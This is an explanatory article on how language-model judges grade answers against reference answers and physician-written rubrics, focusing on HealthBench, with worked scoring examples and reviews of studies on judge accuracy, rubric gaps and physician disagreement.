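Suppose a judge and a reference disagree, one of them is right, and candidates give one answer or the other. The outcome depends on how the judge grades:

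| How the judge grades | Reference right, judge wrong | Reference wrong, judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | Both candidates graded correctly | Both graded incorrectly |
| Follows its own belief | Both graded incorrectly | Both graded correctly |
| Requires agreement with both | Rejects both | Rejects both |
| Accepts agreement with either | Accepts both | Accepts both |

Either compromise misgrades one of the two candidates, whether the reference or the judge is right. Following the reference is better than overriding it if the reference is right in more than half of the cases where the two differ.

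How often this is true depends on the judge as well as the references. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs:

| Judge's own accuracy | Reference right, judge wrong | Reference wrong, judge right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 | 35 |
| 98% | 19 | 49 |

The weaker judge should follow the reference, which is right in 285 of their 320 disagreements. The stronger judge would do better to follow its own answer, which is right in 49 of 68. The case for following the judge's answer is stronger when a larger share of the references is wrong, as in MT-Bench. A highly capable judge that always follows the reference therefore fails to use knowledge that could have revealed wrong references.

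An evaluator seldom knows these numbers in advance, and a judge that overrides references without flagging it produces grades that are hard to interpret. It is safer to have the judge grade strictly by the reference and separately flag any reference that appears wrong, so that a person can decide whether the reference is right.

### Sending disagreements to a person

The evaluator can look for doubtful references before grading begins:

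1. Ask the judge each question without showing it the reference or any candidate answer.
2. Compare its answer with the reference.
3. Send the disagreements to someone who knows the subject, who can confirm the reference, correct it or add another acceptable answer.
4. Grade all the candidates against the reviewed references.

Lee and colleagues used the first two steps to find cases for their own-answer test. Their counts give a rough idea of the workload. GPT-5's answer differed from the reference on 100 of 1,000 SciQ questions and 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions. In many of these cases, neither answer may be wrong. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The counts also don't simply measure knowledge, because the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B differed on only 169 NQ-Open questions.

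In the example with 50 wrong references, a reviewer using the 98% judge would read about 70 questions and find nearly all of the wrong ones. With the 70% judge, the reviewer would read more than 300 questions to find a similar number. A stronger model can do the first step even if a cheaper one does the grading.

Another check is to restate the reference as a candidate answer and have the judge grade it. The restatement agrees with the reference by design, so a rejection suggests that the reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. On SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of restatements when the reference had been replaced with a plausible falsehood and 0.9% when the original reference was used. At those rates, the check would flag about 20 of the 50 wrong references and about 9 of the 950 right ones.

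These figures are optimistic, because Lee and colleagues kept only falsehoods that the judges could recognise. The check also depends on the judge going against the reference. GPT-5 accepted 99.8% of the restated plausible falsehoods, so it would flag almost none of them. For a judge that follows the reference, the evaluator needs to ask the question separately.

Neither check finds answers that the judge misgrades because their equivalence to the reference is hard to see. To find these, the evaluator can run several judges and send the answers they disagree on to a person, as Yan and colleagues did to build their hard set. This will still miss errors that all the judges share and wrong references that match the judge's own mistake.

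All these checks work best with short answers. A judge's advice about a rash would differ from a doctor's in dozens of details, most of them harmless, and a reviewer who had to check every difference would soon have to read every answer.

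## Doctors' criteria in HealthBench

A doctor could spare that reviewer much of the work by deciding in advance which details matter. For example, the doctor might require an answer about a rash to name the signs that call for urgent care, but allow any wording and other advice. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this idea to 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a *rubric*, or list of criteria, for each conversation, and a language model judge checks each answer against it.

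HealthBench combines the two remedies, reference answers and separate scores. Its criteria work like a reference answer broken into parts, because they put the facts a physician expects into the judge's prompt. They also spare the judge from having to work out which facts in a complete reference answer matter. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions, so a developer can calculate a separate score for accuracy or communication.

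### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench over 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running the benchmark, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following.

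Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer contains, and negative ones describe faults. The judge considers one criterion at a time, the arrangement that reduced halo in essay grading, and decides whether the answer meets it. Then

score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / total points of the positive criteria

The guide illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The rubric seems to be made up for the guide, since it includes a "safety" dimension that HealthBench doesn't have, but the arithmetic is the same. Three invented answers would score as follows:

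| Criterion | Points | Polished, no monitoring advice | Plain and too technical | Complete, wrong about storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
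| Is overly technical | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 15/22 = 0.68 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 22/22 = 1.00 |

The polished answer is warm and well organised, but it doesn't tell her to check her blood sugar or explain how to recognise when it is too low. It loses 7 points for this dangerous omission. Better prose can't raise the score, because the answer already has every other available point.

The third answer advises her to keep spare insulin pens in the freezer. Freezing damages insulin, so she could inject doses that don't work. No positive criterion mentions storage, and the answer gets full marks. The penalty for fabricated information might lower the score to 14/22, but only if the judge has learned that insulin mustn't freeze and classifies the mistake as a fabrication. The criteria help with errors the doctors anticipated, but detecting other errors still depends on the judge's own knowledge.

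The polished answer also scores higher than the plain one, even though only the plain one explains monitoring. HealthBench's fixed points keep the judge from choosing its own weights, but an answer's strengths can still outweigh a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring and uses a threshold for coverage instead. A developer worried about one omission could go further and fail every answer that makes it.

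### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the judge and had physicians grade some of the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the resulting data, which contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

GPT-4.1's verdicts had a *macro F1* of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. A judge that always chose "met" would have an F1 of about 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of about 0.44.

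GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, and both figures ranged from 55% to 75%. These percentages are probably macro F1 scores as well, because the physicians gave unanimous verdicts in 77.5% of cases. So 0.709 is a respectable result, but it doesn't mean GPT-4.1 is reliable on individual verdicts.

The check also covered only 34 *consensus criteria*, which describe general behaviour and recur across many conversations, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria each written for a single conversation. Those may be easier to apply, since a judge needs less medical knowledge to check whether a response states a particular fact than to decide whether its advice is appropriate.

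Newer judges don't clearly do better. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three judges on HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdicts 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 77% if their sample had the same mix of verdicts as the full data.

The choice of judge can change a model's score considerably. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 on 250 conversations in Inspect Evals, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. On a set of especially hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The sample and other settings may explain part of these differences.

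### Specialists and judges without criteria

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), compared a language model judge with specialists when nobody had written down the expected facts. The researchers recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, and prepared 25 instructions in each field. The specialists and the judge chose the better of two answers to each instruction, then compared the answers on accuracy, clarity, educational context, personalization and professional standards.

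The judge agreed with the dietitians on overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. If each answer was equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of only 0.36 and 0.28. Agreement also varied between aspects, so the overall figures don't show how well the judge assessed accuracy.

The wording of the aspect questions may be part of the problem. One question is which answer is more accurate "based on current nutritional guidelines" for managing a disease, but it doesn't include what those guidelines recommend. The judge may lack this information, which a dietitian would have. A HealthBench-style criterion would include the recommendation.

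This doesn't prove that criteria would have raised agreement, because choosing between two answers is a different task from checking one requirement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison by testing whether judges can detect incomplete medical answers. It uses the AUC, the chance that a judge rates a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing gives 0.5. With general instructions about completeness, three judges had AUCs of 0.50–0.66 on HealthBench and 0.49–0.56 on MedExpert, a set of answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions.

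When the judges were given the physicians' criteria, their AUCs on HealthBench rose to 0.85–0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result from their main analysis because the labels came from GPT-4.1 grading the answers against the same criteria, so the judges were largely reproducing GPT-4.1's grades.

MedExpert has no ready-made criteria, so a language model wrote them, using similar HealthBench questions as examples. With these criteria, the AUCs were 0.50–0.51, no better than guessing. Self-written references in the finance study had a similar weakness, since a model can't write a criterion for a dangerous omission it can't identify.

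When judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For example, one clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge cited missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the criteria miss mistakes like the one about freezing insulin. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. Other models then made copies of the answers, each with one added error chosen without regard to the criteria. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error changed the diagnosis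 or the patient's care.

Most often, the original and altered answers got the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired version of AUROC, another name for the AUC:

AUROC = share of pairs the original wins + ½ × share of ties

HealthBench's figure was 0.599. Since wins, ties and losses add up to 1, the original's wins exceeded its losses by about 20 percentage points (2 × 0.599 − 1). In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version.

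A better judge would probably not solve this. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result, mainly because the rubrics didn't cover the altered facts. The clinical reviewers agreed that errors in doses and treatment thresholds were important, but the rubrics were especially bad at detecting them. A physician writing a rubric can require the right dose of the expected drug but can't anticipate every other number an answer might include.

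Criteria that do state the relevant fact help the judge. Farrow and colleagues also graded 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, using rubrics that ranged from general to very specific. Specific rubrics narrowed the gap between weak and strong judges, much as expert references did in finance. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubrics lowered the AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. The model that wrote these rubrics had access to information about the correct answers, which gave them an advantage.

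Farrow and colleagues tried two ways of catching the remaining errors:

- *A criterion for each type of error.* This caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. But the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.
- *A web search for each claim.* On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this found and flagged about 78% of the added errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

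The scoring may also favour long answers. Completeness has the largest share of the criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them, while an extra false claim often loses no points because no criterion covers it. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, against 0.49 for the April 2025 models. Some of that gap may reflect differences in length rather than knowledge.

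Models trained on rubric scores may learn to add material even when some of it is wrong. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which this kind of training made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Predicting the verdict without reading the answer

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. In September 2026, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much of the verdict they could predict from the criterion alone:

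1. Four small models answered the HealthBench conversations.
2. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer met each criterion.
3. The researchers trained a text classifier on the criteria and verdicts. The classifier never saw the conversations or the answers.
4. They tested it on the 20% of criteria that they had kept out of training.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80–0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers; guessing would give 0.5. Bagaria and colleagues found a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, which has criteria for answers to research questions. The exact figures may be unreliable, because all 20 results on the held-out criteria match the averages from an earlier cross-validation to three decimal places, which is very unlikely if the two tests used different data.

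A judge's verdicts can be predictable even if it takes the answers into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 90% of answers recommend seeing a doctor and 10% give the exact dose of a second-choice drug. Someone who always predicts "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second will be right 90% of the time, even if the judge is perfect.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests on HealthBench. In the first, a model wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meeting the criterion and one violating it. Qwen gave the right verdict on both answers in 37.7% of the pairs, the same verdict on both in 44.4%, and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. A judge flipping a coin would get both right in 25% of pairs. Assuming the answers met or violated the criteria as intended, Qwen was right on about 60% of individual answers.

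Then they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. Qwen's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. This test is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If one version requires the answer to recommend aspirin and the other requires it to advise against aspirin, an answer that doesn't mention aspirin meets neither. In nearly all the cases without the expected change, Qwen judged both versions "not met".

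The first test is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B is a poor judge of these criteria, but HealthBench's official scores come from GPT-4.1, which Bagaria and colleagues didn't test. Developers who run the benchmark with a small judge to save money should repeat the first test before trusting the scores. The evidence for ResearchRubrics is even weaker because the researchers reported only the prediction test.

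Even with a perfect judge, a criterion that nearly every model meets raises those models' scores without helping to rank them. A score of 0.6 therefore partly reflects how many easy requirements the physicians included.

### Who writes the criteria, and what happens when they disagree

HealthBench averages about 185 criteria per physician. A benchmark in law or engineering would need its own specialists, who would have to know the correct answer and also predict what an incomplete or dangerous answer might get wrong.

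Specialists also must decide how many points each requirement is worth. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians set these weights without stating a reason or linking the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes their basis easier to check, but only for questions the guidelines cover.

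In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The new benchmark covers consultations about care, clinical documents and medical research, and OpenAI selected cases that were difficult for its current models. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that OpenAI claims GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on this benchmark, even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access.

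Most of the new criteria agree with published clinical guidelines. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the two using a language model and manual checks. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, the guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28 and didn't address 67. For the other nine, the guidelines stated that evidence or consensus was lacking.

But HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench questions that Farrow and colleagues used. In their test, HealthBench Professional's scores barely distinguished original answers from those with added errors. More careful review can make each criterion more trustworthy, but it can't make up for missing criteria.

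Extra reviewers should help most when physicians can resolve the cause of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of those where neither applied. Physicians may find it easier to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty than to agree on what it should assume about a patient whose age or medication is missing.

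Supplying the missing information could therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Differences in how strict the physicians were also explained little. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of answer and criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't predict it from the text.

In 94% of the cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagree there is no majority for the judge to match. Leaving out these ties would make a benchmark less informative about borderline answers. A third physician could break the tie, but a 2–1 vote is weak evidence that a judge who agrees with the minority is wrong. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases would show how many of its apparent mistakes occur where physicians also disagree.
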